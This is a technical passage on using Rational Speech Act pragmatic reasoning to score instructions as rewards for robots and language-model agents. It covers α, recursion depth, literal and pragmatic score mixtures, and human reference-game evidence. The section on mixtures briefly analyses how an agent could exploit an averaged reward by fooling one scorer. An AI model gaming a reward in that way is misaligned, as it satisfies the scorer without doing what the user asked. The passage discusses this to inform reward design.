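At α = 0, the speaker ignores how informative an instruction is and chooses at random among the true ones. She says "pick up a cup" with probability 1 for the blue cup, 1/2 for the red cup and 1/3 for the sink. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, while the literal listener gives each trajectory 1/3. So even at α = 0, a listener who reasons about the speaker penalises a trajectory for having many true descriptions.

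This depends on each instruction being either true or false of a trajectory. A pretrained model, however, gives even a badly fitting instruction a small positive probability. Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so at α = 0 the speaker is equally likely to choose any of the K instructions, whatever the trajectory. Her choice therefore carries no information, and the pragmatic listener's belief stays at the prior p(τ). If a designer used that belief as a reward, a robot told to put the red cup in the sink would get the same reward for lifting the blue cup as for following the instruction, given equal priors.

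At ordinary values of α, the difference between hard and soft scores can be small. If the literal listener treats a false instruction as 0.01 times as applicable as a true one, the beliefs for "pick up a cup" at α = 1 are 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12, almost the same as with hard truth values. But at α = 0.1 they are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, compared with 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 for hard truth values. A designer who wants a literal score should stop at depth 0, because lowering α leads to a count of true descriptions if truth values are hard and to a reward that ignores the instruction if they are soft.

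### Adding rounds

In the second round, the speaker expects the listener to lean towards the blue cup already. At α = 1, her probability of saying "pick up a cup" when she wants the red cup falls from 0.40 to 0.27, and when she wants it in the sink from 0.18 to 0.08. The listener's beliefs shift accordingly, and they keep shifting in later rounds:

| Rounds at α = 1 | τ1: blue cup | τ2: red cup | τ3: red cup in the sink |
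|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Five rounds at α = 1 give nearly the same beliefs as one round at α = 4. Raising both settings together has a much stronger effect, and two rounds at α = 4 give the blue cup a probability above 0.999.

At α = 1, with equal priors and no costs, the recursion is simple enough to do by hand. The literal listener's probabilities form a grid with a row for each trajectory and a column for each instruction. The speaker's step rescales each row to sum to one, and the listener's step does the same to each column. *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model* (Yuan, Monroe and colleagues, 2018) identifies this as the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, a standard method for making the rows and columns of a grid all sum to one. It converges if we can pair every instruction with a different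 trajectory that it correctly describes.

The kitchen has only one such pairing, and it determines the limit. "Put the red cup in the sink" is true only of τ3, so the single entry in its column must be 1. That leaves 0 for the other two instructions in τ3's row. "Pick up the red cup" can then refer only to τ2, which leaves only τ1 for "pick up a cup". With unlimited depth, "pick up a cup" therefore means only the blue one, and a robot that lifts the red cup gets no reward, even though it did what the user literally asked.

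With soft scores, the process stops short of this. For just the two cups and the instructions "pick up a cup" and "pick up the red cup", the scores form a table with a and b in one row and c and d in the other. Yuan and colleagues show that rescaling rows and columns never changes the ratio ad/bc. If "red" is 0.01 times as applicable to the blue cup as to the red one, the ratio is 100, and the listener's belief in the blue cup after "pick up a cup" converges to √100 / (√100 + 1) = 0.91, compared with 1 for a hard zero.

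Each round raises the same ratio to the power α, while the priors, costs and rescaling cancel out. At α = 2, a ratio of 100 becomes 10,000 after one round and 100 million after two. At α = 0.5, it becomes 10, then 3.2, then 1.8. As the ratio approaches 1, the two instructions come to mean the same thing and the listener returns to the prior. Depth therefore strengthens the association between instructions and trajectories when α is above 1, and gradually erases it when α is below 1 and scores are soft.

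Hard truth values limit the erosion because a false instruction stays false no matter how many rounds follow. In the original kitchen at α = 0.5, the beliefs settle at 0.64, 0.24 and 0.11, close to the beliefs after a single round at α = 1.

### What the recursion maximises

It is natural to expect each extra round to make communication more successful, since each speaker adapts to the latest listener. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that this need not happen. They showed that the recursion maximises

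G = H(g | τ) + α · E[log L(τ | g) − C(g)]

The second term contains the expected utility, which is the average log probability the listener gives to the trajectory the speaker had in mind, minus the cost of the instruction. H(g | τ) is the entropy of the speaker's choices, which is high when she chooses almost at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret randomness as low effort, because picking exactly the right words takes care.

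Each speaker step finds the speaker that maximises G for the current listener, and each listener step finds the listener that maximises G for the current speaker, so G never falls. The listener step can raise G only by raising expected utility, because the entropy doesn't depend on the listener. But the speaker step can raise G by giving up some utility for higher entropy, in which case an extra round makes communication worse.

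Whether this trade raises G depends on α. Suppose there are K equally likely trajectories, K instructions, no costs and soft scores. If the speaker chooses completely at random, her entropy is log K and the expected utility is −log K, so G is (1 − α) log K. If every instruction refers to exactly one trajectory, entropy, expected utility and G are all zero. G is therefore higher for the random speaker when α is below 1 and for the one-to-one code when α is above 1. In a simulation with three meanings and three words, Zaslavsky and colleagues found that expected utility fell with recursion depth at α = 0.9 and rose at α = 1.2.

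These assumptions matter because, with hard truth values, a completely random speaker would say false things, so the recursion cannot reach that solution. In the kitchen at α = 0.5, expected utility still rises, from −0.82 in the first round to −0.65 in the third. Zaslavsky and colleagues also show that unequal costs can move the critical value of α or create several. Since α determines the solution the recursion approaches and depth determines how close it gets, raising α and adding rounds are not interchangeable in general, even though they had similar effects in the kitchen.

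Zaslavsky and colleagues also propose a variant based on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with efficient compression. In this variant, the speaker multiplies each instruction's usual score by how often she uses that instruction overall. This removes the standard speaker's tendency, when α is low, to spread her choices over many phrases for no communicative reason. When they added a word that applied to every object and set α to 0.5, the standard speaker used all the words almost equally, while the variant speaker used only the general one.

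Earlier simulations by Yuan and colleagues had suggested that more depth always helps. They generated random grids of true and false descriptions, 200 for each size, with a 10% chance that any given description was true. At α = 1, the listener's accuracy rose with every increase in depth up to 50 rounds, but most of the gain came in the first few rounds. Accuracy rose further when the speaker and listener both kept only their few most likely options at each step, because they settled on a nearly one-to-one code sooner. Keeping two options worked better than keeping one, which sometimes locked the pair into mismatched codes.

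In these simulations, each speaker knows exactly how deeply her listener reasons. A designer can add rounds of recursion to a reward model, but that doesn't make users choose their instructions to match, so the gain in accuracy may not carry over.

### The acting agent's rationality

Models of goal inference have a second rationality parameter, which describes the agent carrying out the task. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives the standard form. Written with rewards instead of costs, it adds a multiplier β to the maximum-entropy model of behaviour:

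p(τ | g) ∝ exp(β · total reward of τ under g)

At β = 0 the agent behaves at random, and at high β it almost always takes the best trajectory. So β describes how reliably the agent acts on its goal, while α describes how carefully the user chooses her words. Either can be high when the other is low.

The two parameters meet when a designer uses this model of behaviour as the literal listener. Suppose a trajectory earns a reward of 1 if the instruction is true of it and 0 if not. A false trajectory is then e^(−β) times as likely as a true one, so the factor of 0.01 in the soft kitchen corresponds to β = 4.6. The speaker's rule becomes:

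S₁(g | τ) ∝ exp(αβ · total reward of τ under g) / Z_g^α

Z_g is the partition function, the term that corrects for goals that many trajectories satisfy. The reward is multiplied by αβ, but α and β can't be treated as a single setting, because only α acts as a power on Z_g, and Z_g itself depends on β. With α = 1 and β = 4.6, the beliefs for "pick up a cup" are 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12. With α = 4 and β = 1.15, the product is the same but the beliefs are 0.73, 0.21 and 0.05. If a robot often fails at what it is trying to do, the designer should lower β rather than α, because lowering α would treat the robot's clumsiness as vagueness by the user.

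### What people do

Most human estimates of α and depth come from reference games, in which a speaker uses a word or picture to indicate one of several objects. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) analysed data from 51 listeners and 50 speakers, who each completed 66 trials with monsters and robots wearing hats or scarves. There were messages for monsters and hats but none for robots or scarves.

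In a simple trial, the message might be "red hat" when a robot and a green monster both wear red hats. The speaker could have said "green monster" but had no word for the robot, so the robot is the better guess. In a complex trial, the message might be "green monster" when one green monster has a red hat, another has a blue hat, and a robot also has a red hat. "Blue hat" would have identified the monster with the blue hat, so the one with the red hat is the better guess. Each monster has two true descriptions, so counting descriptions doesn't help.

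Listeners chose the better guess in 77% of simple trials and 57% of complex ones. On average, they resembled a standard pragmatic listener, which with equal priors and one round of recursion at α = 1 would score 75% and 60%, but individual listeners differed. In Franke and Degen's fitted model, about 30% of listeners were literal, 56% reasoned about a speaker who chooses true messages at random, and 14% reasoned about an informative speaker. The second group reasoned like a pragmatic listener at α = 0 with hard truth values, so they could solve simple trials but not complex ones. The data were about 36 billion times less likely if 95% of listeners reasoned about an informative speaker. Speakers were much more uniform, and about 84% of them chose informative messages assuming the listener was literal.

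*Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) questioned whether listeners reason about speakers at all in such games. Across three experiments, about 2,460 listeners each made a single choice. The paper compared the pragmatic model at α = 1 with a literal baseline that used only the word's meaning and how noticeable each object was. Excluding cases where the models were certain, the baseline's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61 in the first experiment, against 0.52 for the pragmatic model. In the other two experiments, the models did not differ significantly overall. Listeners behaved pragmatically in only 2 of the 24 conditions, both involving colour words. Telling listeners they had to help defuse a bomb made the task more engaging but did not make them pragmatic in the other conditions.

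Sikos and colleagues describe their baseline as essentially the pragmatic model at α = 0. This is true in their design because every object has one colour word and one shape word, so all objects have the same number of true descriptions. Their experiments therefore cannot distinguish people who read literally from people who count each object's true descriptions. The baseline and the α = 0 model would differ in the kitchen, where the trajectories have one, two and three true descriptions.

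Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Teasing apart models of pragmatics using optimal reference game design*, searched all valid grids of four words and four objects for those on which the models disagreed most. The objects were trays holding several items, and the speaker named one item. In the first game, two trays held the named item, one with two items and the other with four. Of 111 listeners, 71% chose the two-item tray and 24% chose the four-item tray. The pragmatic model fitted best at α = 1.4, with a correlation of 0.998, while a model that split its guesses evenly between the two trays reached 0.807.

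That result supports pragmatic reasoning, but the second game makes it harder to interpret. In the second game, the standard pragmatic model favoured a tray with three items over one with two, because the smaller tray had an item that would have identified it uniquely. People preferred the smaller tray, by 71% to 23%. The best α for the standard model fell to 0.01, and even then its predictions differed significantly from people's choices. The rate-distortion variant fitted well over a wide range of α. Counting true descriptions would also favour the smaller tray in both games, by 2 to 1 in the first and 3 to 2 in the second, assuming equal priors. Choosing the tray on which the named item stands out most would favour it in both games too.

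*The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) also weakens the evidence for counting. Mayn asked participants to explain their strategies and found that some had used visual features of the monster-and-robot pictures to reach the right answer without pragmatic reasoning. With less biased pictures and a much larger sample, participants still differed, but they fell along a continuum rather than into three clear groups. Mayn also tested the α = 0 case directly by telling listeners that a simple computer program chose true descriptions at random. The pragmatic model predicts that listeners should still favour objects with fewer true descriptions, but most interpreted the messages literally.

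Some of the variation between people reflects general ability. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) found that people who were better at logical reasoning or at reasoning about other minds made more pragmatic inferences. In Mayn's experiments, listeners also read an ambiguous message more literally when they thought it came from a four-year-old than when they thought it came from an adult, and they adapted to individual speakers over the course of a game. A single α for all users would miss these differences.

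The fitted values also depend on the model:

| Study | People and model | Fitted rationality | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degen and colleagues | Listeners, mixed depths | 4.8 | 0.63 on average |
| Degen and colleagues | Speakers, mixed depths | 8.9 | 0.82 on average |
| Franke and Degen | Listeners, all alike | 1.6 | fixed at 1 |
| Franke and Degen | Speakers, all alike | 2.5 | fixed at 1 |
| Franke and Degen | Listeners, mixed depths | 5.9 | varies by person |
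| Franke and Degen | Speakers, mixed depths | 3.3 | varies by person |
| Zaslavsky and colleagues | Listeners, standard model | 0.9 | 1 |
| Zaslavsky and colleagues | Listeners, rate-distortion variant | 1.2 | 5 |
| Zhou and colleagues, first game | Listeners, standard model | 1.4 | fixed at 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, second game | Listeners, standard model | 0.01 | fixed at 1 |

Degen and colleagues multiply their parameter by the probability of success rather than its logarithm, so their 4.8 and 8.9 are on a different scale from α as defined here. In Franke and Degen's mixed model, the same parameter also controls how consistently the literal and counting listeners follow their own preferences, so the 5.9 for listeners partly measures that consistency. The two fits by Zaslavsky and colleagues, one with a depth of 1 and the other with a depth of 5, correlate almost equally well with the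 same data, at 0.98 and 0.97, so a good fit alone doesn't identify the depth.

For a reward, the values of α fitted to speakers are more relevant than those fitted to listeners. The reward model takes the listener's role, and its inferences are sound if users choose their words informatively, even if other people would not draw the same inferences. Speakers in these games did choose informatively. In the first experiment by Sikos and colleagues, when one word fitted only the intended object and the other also fitted a second object, speakers chose the unique word 94% of the time if it named a shape and 90% if it named a colour. At α = 1 the model predicts 67%. Taken at face value, the observed shares imply an α of about 4.0 for shapes and 3.2 for colours, above the 2.5 that Franke and Degen fitted to speakers as a single group.

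These are probably overestimates for a user in a kitchen, who has no short list of words to choose from and may not have one particular cup in mind.

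## How are literal and pragmatic scores mixed?

A designer who doesn't fully trust either score can compute both and combine them. The two usual ways are a product, in which each score is raised to a power, and an average. The mixing weight w is 0 for the literal score alone and 1 for the pragmatic score alone:

Product: literal^(1 − w) × pragmatic^w

Average: (1 − w) × literal + w × pragmatic

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, (1 − w) log literal + w log pragmatic.

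### Products and averages in the kitchen

For "pick up a cup", the literal listener treats the three trajectories equally, while the pragmatic listener at α = 4 strongly favours the blue cup. Mixing them at w = 0.5, and rescaling the product to sum to one, gives:

| For "pick up a cup" | τ1: blue cup | τ2: red cup | τ3: red cup in the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
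| Pragmatic listener, α = 4 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The two mixtures differ most on the sink. Under the pragmatic listener, the blue cup is 87 times as likely as the sink. The product takes the square root of that ratio, so the cup is 9.3 times as likely. In the average, the cup is only 3.5 times as likely, because half of the sink's literal score still counts however low its pragmatic score falls.

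In a product, a pragmatic score near zero nearly rules a trajectory out. With unlimited recursion, the pragmatic listener gives the red cup and the sink a probability of 0, and so does the product at any w above 0, even 0.01. The average at w = 0.5 gives each of them 0.17 and the remaining option 0.67, so it penalizes the robot less for bringing the thirsty user a red cup.

However, an agent can exploit an average more easily, because it may need to fool only one scorer, while a product requires a reasonable score from both. Suppose an odd trajectory fools the pragmatic scorer into giving it 1.00, but the literal scorer gives it 0.01. An honest trajectory scores 0.40 and 0.60. At w = 0.5, the odd trajectory scores slightly higher under the average (0.505 to 0.500), but the honest one scores higher under the product (0.49 to 0.10).

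In an average, the effect of the weight w also depends on the scores' scale, and in a product it depends on how widely their logarithms vary. Doubling every pragmatic score leaves the product's ranking unchanged but gives the pragmatic score more influence in the average, so an average needs both scores on a common scale. If the pragmatic log scores vary five times as much between trajectories as the literal ones, the two have equal influence in a product at w = 1/6, not at 1/2.

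The average is the natural choice when the designer thinks each user is either literal or pragmatic. The weight w is then the probability that this user is pragmatic, given what she said.

### When a product is the same as a prior weight

At α = 1, a product of the two kitchen listeners gave the same numbers as a weight on the trajectory's prior. We can prove this for a speaker who reasons for one round about the same literal listener, with no costs:

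S₁(g | τ) = L₀(τ | g) / Σ L₀(τ | g′)

The sum runs over all K instructions. If they are equally likely, the trajectory's prior p(τ) is the average of L₀(τ | g′) over them, so the sum equals K · p(τ). Therefore:

log S₁(g | τ) = log L₀(τ | g) − log p(τ) − log K

Using S₁ as the pragmatic score in the product gives:

(1 − w) log L₀(τ | g) + w log S₁(g | τ) = log L₀(τ | g) − w log p(τ) − w log K

The last term is the same for every trajectory. The remaining terms are score B, which subtracts the trajectory's prior, with λ = w. Tuning both w and λ in this case means tuning the same setting twice. Using the pragmatic listener's belief instead of the speaker's probability changes nothing if the trajectories were equally likely before the user spoke.

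The equivalence fails when α is not 1. The product then becomes, apart from the same kind of constant:

[1 + w(α − 1)] · log L₀(τ | g) − w · log Σ L₀(τ | g′)^α

The subtracted term is no longer the logarithm of a prior. In the table above, where α = 4, matching the product's gap between the blue cup and the sink requires λ = 1.31, but matching its gap between the two cups requires λ = 0.98, so no single prior weight gives both. A second round of recursion also breaks the equivalence, because the second speaker starts from the pragmatic listener. Estimating p(τ) from real requests or the robot's habits breaks it too when the modelled speaker treats all K instructions as equally likely.

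The equivalence most often fails because the speaker and the listener are separately trained networks. If both had learned the same joint distribution perfectly, the equivalence would hold by Bayes' rule. In practice they make different errors, which depend on the instruction and the trajectory together, so no choice of p(τ) can reproduce them. Multiplying the two networks' scores can work better than using either alone simply because their errors partly cancel. The trained speaker contrasts g with alternatives only because its probabilities over all possible sentences must sum to one, not by comparing g with a list of them.

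### Why systems kept the literal score

Most published mixing weights come from four systems built between 2016 and 2018. All four used small neural networks, so their weights are not sensible defaults for current models, but their reasons for mixing still apply.

The instruction-following agent of Fried and colleagues, the one that stopped before the sofa, shows the usual procedure. The base listener, a network that maps directions to actions, proposes 40 action sequences by beam search, which builds sequences step by step and keeps only the most probable ones. A separately trained speaker then calculates how likely each sequence would be to produce the user's instruction. The agent carries out the sequence with the highest value of:

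S(g | τ)^w × L(τ | g)^(1 − w)

Using the speaker's score alone would be closer to the standard pragmatic listener, but Fried and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the base listener's score. The first is that people vary in how much they reason about each other. This argument comes from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017), which points out that a listener is often unsure whether to read more into a statement or take it at face value.

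Mayn's listeners, who adjusted to individual speakers, fit this argument. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) also describes listeners who took "the tall cup" to imply a contrast with a short one when they heard it from one speaker but not from another, apparently because they did not believe the second speaker chose her modifiers for a reason. A single w for all users is therefore a compromise, as is a single α.

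Language models also differ in how firmly they hold to a pragmatic reading. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models chose the pragmatic reading of underspecified instructions from a pragmatic speaker 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of the time, without examples or instructions to do so. When feedback suggested that this reading was probably wrong, they still chose it 79%, 92.4% and 70% of the time. A score from such a model that is meant to be literal may therefore already contain some contrast, and an explicit w would add to it.

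The second reason is calibration. Fried and colleagues trained each network to predict outputs from the inputs in its training data, so its probabilities may be unreliable for unusual inputs, such as a strange sequence of actions given to the speaker. Andreas and Klein (2016) had raised a similar worry in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*. A system that writes captions by optimising only the listener's response may find sentences that make the listener choose correctly but no longer resemble human language. Calibration matters more when the score is used as a reward, because training pushes the agent towards trajectories that the model overrates.

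### The weights they chose

In each row below, w is the share of the total score that comes from the score the designers added to the base model. For the caption writer, the base model is a literal speaker and the added score comes from a listener. For the other systems, the base model is a listener. All figures are accuracies or success rates in per cent.

| Task | Chosen w | Base score alone (w = 0) | Mixture | Added score alone (w = 1) |
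|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing one of two scenes | 0.98 | 66 | 83 | more accurate, less fluent |
| Choosing a colour, with a trained speaker | 0.51 | 83.30 | 84.72 | 80.51 |
| Choosing a colour, with a pragmatic listener | 1.15 | 83.30 | 83.98 | 83.95 |
| Following a one-sentence direction | not reported | 68.4 | 71.6 | not reported |
| Navigating unfamiliar buildings | 0.95 | 43.7 | 54.6 | not much lower |

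The first row comes from Andreas and Klein, whose system had to describe a scene so that a person could tell it apart from a second one. They sampled ten captions for each of 100 pairs of scenes, asked people to rate all 1,000 for accuracy and fluency, and then calculated which captions the system would have chosen at each weight. The literal speaker alone gave fluent but generic captions, while the listener alone gave accurate but less fluent ones. Giving the literal speaker a weight of 0.02 raised fluency to 4.8 out of 5, matching the literal speaker alone, without losing much accuracy. On the test set, people picked the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 64% for the literal speaker.

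Such a small weight can work because sentence probabilities vary so widely. If one caption is 10,000 times as probable as another, a weight of 0.02 turns this into a factor of 1.2. That is enough to decide between two captions that the listener understands almost equally well, but not enough to favor one that would lead the listener to the wrong scene. The literal score can therefore still matter when the pragmatic score has a weight of 0.98. A designer who replaced the speaker with a model whose probabilities vary less would need to choose the weight again.

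Monroe and colleagues studied a game in which one player describes one of three colour patches and the other has to find it. They tuned their weights by grid search on 3,500 held-out examples. The third row of the table goes beyond the fully pragmatic score, with a w of 1.15 that gives the literal score a weight of −0.15, and they conclude that their pragmatic listener was not quite pragmatic enough.

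This only weakly supports using a stronger contrast in a reward. They tuned rationality in the same search and got a low value, α = 0.544. By the formula for α other than 1, the mixture still gives the literal fit a positive weight of about 0.48, so the high w partly makes up for the low α. The mixture also raised accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points over the pragmatic listener alone, a difference that was not significant.

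Fried and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each domain on development data, but they report neither the chosen values nor the accuracy of the speaker's score alone. Their largest gains came when the agent had to follow several sentences in a row, with accuracy rising from 24.8% to 34.1% in one version of the navigation task and from 13.5% to 24.5% in the other. Resolving an ambiguity helps more in these cases because an early mistake can ruin the rest of the route.

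The last row comes from *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu and colleagues, 2018), whose agent moved through photographs of real buildings. The agent considered up to 40 routes per instruction, each ending in a different place. Fried, Hu and colleagues chose w = 0.95 because it worked best on both validation sets. The speaker's score raised success only from 68.4% to 70.1% in buildings the agent had seen in training, but by 10.9 points in unfamiliar ones. In one example, the instruction mentioned a bedroom with a table clock, and there were two bedrooms. The agent entered the wrong one without the speaker but found the clock with it.

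Larger weights on the speaker also made this agent take more actions, probably because the base model's score is a product of action probabilities, which can only fall as a route gets longer, while the speaker's score is higher for routes that pass everything the instruction mentions. If the same holds for a trajectory reward, changing w would change how long the agent prefers to act as well as how it interprets the instruction.

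Using the speaker alone did not reduce success much, but the base model had already selected the 40 routes. The literal score had therefore filtered the candidates before the mixing started, as it had with the ten household plans of Logeswaran and colleagues. An agent in training has no such filter unless the designer adds one, so this result does not show that a designer can drop the literal score in training.

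### Contrast or a second opinion

In most of these systems, the mixture added both a contrast and a second trained model, and either could have produced the gain. Fried and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of networks fixed at 20. One agent used 20 base listeners and the other used 10 listeners and 10 speakers:

| Domain | 10 listeners | 20 listeners | 10 listeners and 10 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
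| Navigation, one sentence | 68.4 | 68.5 | 71.6 |
| Alchemy (mixing coloured liquids) | 69.7 | 70.1 | 72.0 |
| Scene (moving people around) | 70.9 | 71.9 | 72.7 |
| Tangrams (rearranging shapes) | 69.6 | 69.1 | 69.6 |

For navigation, nearly all of the gain depended on the speakers. In Scene, extra listeners alone accounted for 1.0 of the 1.8 points gained. Speakers therefore add something that more listeners do not, but the benefit could still come from speakers making different errors than listeners, rather than from contrasting instructions.

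The colour game more cleanly separates the effect of explicit contrast from the effect of adding a second model, because its pragmatic listener is built from the literal listener, while the other added score comes from a trained speaker. The trained speaker was the worst of the three models on its own, at 80.5%, yet mixing it with the literal listener raised accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with about 0.7 for the pragmatic listener. A mixture of all three reached 84.8%, which was not significantly better than the mixture without the pragmatic listener. In this game, then, adding a second model helped more than adding explicit contrast.

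In one example, the description was "drab green not the bluer one" and the target was a greyish green. The literal listener interpreted the words without access to the other patches and assigned a brighter green a probability of more than 99%. The pragmatic listener still assigned the brighter green 95%, because contrasting the description with its alternatives did not correct the error it inherited from the literal listener. A listener derived from a speaker trained to describe colours in context assigned the target 94%.

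Monroe and colleagues call their mixtures weighted averages, but the mixtures are products, so a very low probability from one listener can effectively rule out a color. In the same example, the product of the literal and speaker-based listeners, with nearly equal weights, gave the target 92% because the speaker-based listener made the brighter green extremely unlikely. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would have narrowly favored the brighter green.

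In another example, the pragmatic listener helped. The literal listener took "blue" to mean a bright cyan and gave the ordinary blue a probability of only 9%. But a speaker who meant the cyan had many good descriptions to choose from, while almost no description would have led this listener to the ordinary blue. The pragmatic listener took this into account and gave the ordinary blue 68%. Monroe and colleagues warn that the same reasoning does harm when the hard-to-describe colour is the wrong one. A reward could similarly favour a trajectory because the model cannot describe it well.

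The base models may also have learned some contrast from their data. In *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, Monroe (2018) assumes that the human descriptions in this dataset are already pragmatic, and expects training the model through the pragmatic step to work better than adding the step afterwards. Adding the step to a trained model risks counting the same contrast twice.

Mixing is slow when every score requires several models, so a designer may want to train one network to imitate the mixed scores. Andreas and Klein tried this with their caption writer. The imitator reached 69% on the development set, close to the literal speaker's 66% and far below the 83% of the mixture it was trained to imitate. They suggest that the reasoning may be hard for a shallow network to copy, or that randomly paired scenes were too easy to tell apart for the network to learn it. The second problem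 could also affect a reward model trained on randomly chosen alternatives.

Recent work with language models still uses the product. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), a model gives a clue to tell a listener where a target lies on a scale. It scores each of 32 clues by multiplying the probability that a literal speaker would give the clue by the probability that a literal listener would then find the target. Both exponents are 1, so the highest-scoring clue is the same as at w = 0.5. But when the model samples a clue, it chooses the highest-scoring clues more often than it would with exponents of 0.5.

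### A mixture used as a training reward

None of these systems trained an agent on the mixed score. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* did something close to this with a method called goal-baseline regularisation. Besides the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", the designer writes a neutral baseline, such as "a humanoid robot". CLIP turns the goal, the baseline and the current image into vectors g, b and s, each of length one. With w for the strength of the regularisation, which the paper calls α, the reward is:

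R = 1 − ½ ‖w · proj(s) + (1 − w) · s − g‖²

Here proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. At w = 0, the reward is the ordinary CLIP score, the cosine between s and g. We can see what higher values do by splitting the distance into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it:

R = 1 − ½ (distance from proj(s) to g)² − ½ (1 − w)² (distance from s to the line)²

The second distance covers everything in the image that doesn't distinguish the goal from the baseline, such as the background. Its weight shrinks with the square of 1 − w, so a quarter of this penalty remains at w = 0.5 and none at w = 1. If we number positions on the line from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the goal, the image's position is:

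½ + (s · g − s · b) / ‖g − b‖²

At full strength, the reward therefore depends only on how much better the image matches the goal than the baseline, which makes it a contrastive score with one alternative. Between the extremes, the mixing happens between the vectors, so the reward is neither a product nor an average of two scores, and a value of w from the kitchen has no direct equivalent here.

The researchers found that most intermediate strengths worked better than 0 or 1. In a simple task where a car has to reach the top of a hill, stronger regularisation made the shape of the reward more like that of the hill, as long as the scene had realistic textures. With these textures, agents succeeded every time at most strengths, but no agent learned the task without them.

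For the kneeling humanoid, the researchers compared the reward with human labels of which images showed kneeling. Regularisation brought the reward closer to the labels for all four sizes of CLIP model, especially the small ones. But better agreement did not guarantee better behaviour. Without regularisation, the agent trained with the largest model knelt in every test, so its success rate could not improve, while agents trained with the three smaller models never succeeded.

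The main humanoid results all used strength 0. Agents succeeded in every test on five of eight tasks, in 64% of tests with hands on hips, and never with arms crossed or standing on one leg. When the researchers tried regularisation on those last three tasks, a strength of 0.2 did about as well as 0, while 0.4 and 0.6 did worse. A large model may already ignore most of the irrelevant features, so a strong projection would mainly discard useful ones. The evidence is limited because one of the researchers judged success from videos, and human evaluation was too expensive for a full comparison of strengths on trained agents.

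Contrast with a neutral baseline also differs from the pragmatic listener's contrast. With "a kitchen with cups" as the baseline for "pick up a cup", the reward would measure whether the robot had picked up a cup at all. It would not score the red cup lower on the grounds that the user could have said "red". But a neutral baseline gives little help in distinguishing goals that look alike. The researchers think that CLIP failed on crossed arms and hands on hips because both look much like ordinary standing. Using "a humanoid robot standing up" as the baseline would target that difference, though they did not test it. The reverse would be riskier, because if the goal were standing up and the baseline were standing with hands on hips, the reward could penalise a robot for where it put its hands, which the instruction had left open.

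## Why does the same setting act more strongly with some alternatives than with others?

The settings λ, α and w all scale differences between scores. The size of those differences depends on which alternatives are on the list and how the model scores a match. Adding one instruction, or switching from summed to averaged log-probabilities, can change the strength of the contrast as much as doubling α.

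### The ceiling at log K

Suppose a designer divides g's fit by the total fit of all K instructions, weighting them equally. The result is g's share. A model that couldn't tell the instructions apart would give each a share of 1/K, so the gain over chance is:

log(share of g) − log(1/K) = log K + log(share of g)

A share can't exceed 1, so the gain can't exceed log K, which is 1.10 for the three kitchen instructions and 3.00 for a list of twenty. For "pick up a cup", lifting the blue cup gets the full 1.10 because no other instruction on the list allows it. If the designer weights instructions by how often people use them, the maximum gain becomes minus the logarithm of g's weight. That maximum is 0.22 for an instruction that users give 80% of the time and 2.30 for one they give 10% of the time.

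The gain has a ceiling but no floor. If one alternative fits a trajectory 1,000 times better than g does, the gain on a three-instruction list is about −5.8. Setting α = 2 squares the fits, which lowers the gain to −12.7 but leaves the ceiling at 1.10. So when the reward is the logarithm of the share, raising α makes the penalties larger without raising the best possible reward.

The ceiling for a given λ also depends on K, the number of instructions in the list. If the trajectory's prior is the average of p(τ | g) over the list, the contrastive part of score B can add at most λ log K. A weight of 0.5 with nine instructions therefore has the same ceiling as a weight of 1 with three.

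### An exact mixture over five strategies

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a contrast of this kind to make language models solve the same problem in several different ways. Each prompt starts with a strategy number from 1 to 5, which corresponds to the instruction, and the model's answer corresponds to the trajectory. For each token (a word or word fragment) of the answer, the reward is its log-probability given that number, minus the logarithm of its average probability over all five numbers. The team could compute this average exactly because there were only five numbers.

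Each token can score at most log 5, or 1.61, but the total can be higher. After a few tokens, the answer often reveals which number was in the prompt. An average over whole answers would account for this and limit the total to 1.61. *UpSkill* averages as if the five numbers were equally likely again at every token, so a 100-token answer could score up to 161. Scoring trajectories step by step in this way would keep rewarding the agent for a distinction it had already made.

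In a puzzle where a small model had to combine two digits to make a third, training on correctness alone gave a 79.3% success rate with either one attempt or five. Adding a contrastive term, capped at 1.0 and given a weight of 0.5, raised success within five attempts to 89.7% but cut single-attempt success to 39.0%. On school maths problems, the method raised five-attempt accuracy by about 3% on average for two larger models without hurting single-attempt accuracy, but a third, smaller model got worse.

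The same weight also had opposite effects on two versions of the puzzle model when training included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It raised five-attempt success from 79.3% to 87.0% after a short warm-up and lowered it from 94.0% to 88.3% after a longer one. The alternatives were identical, so a weight's effect depends on more than the list of alternatives. The strategy numbers mean nothing before training, so any difference in behaviour between them is acceptable. But an instruction already has a meaning, and a robot can make its behaviour more distinctive without following the instruction any better.

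### Picking the true instruction from a list

Contrastive training usually works by asking a model to pick the true partner from a list. Woodrow and Piech restate the derivation that connects this task to pointwise mutual information. In our terms, we hide a trajectory's true instruction among K − 1 distractors, which we draw at random according to how often people use them. The probability that candidate i is the true one is:

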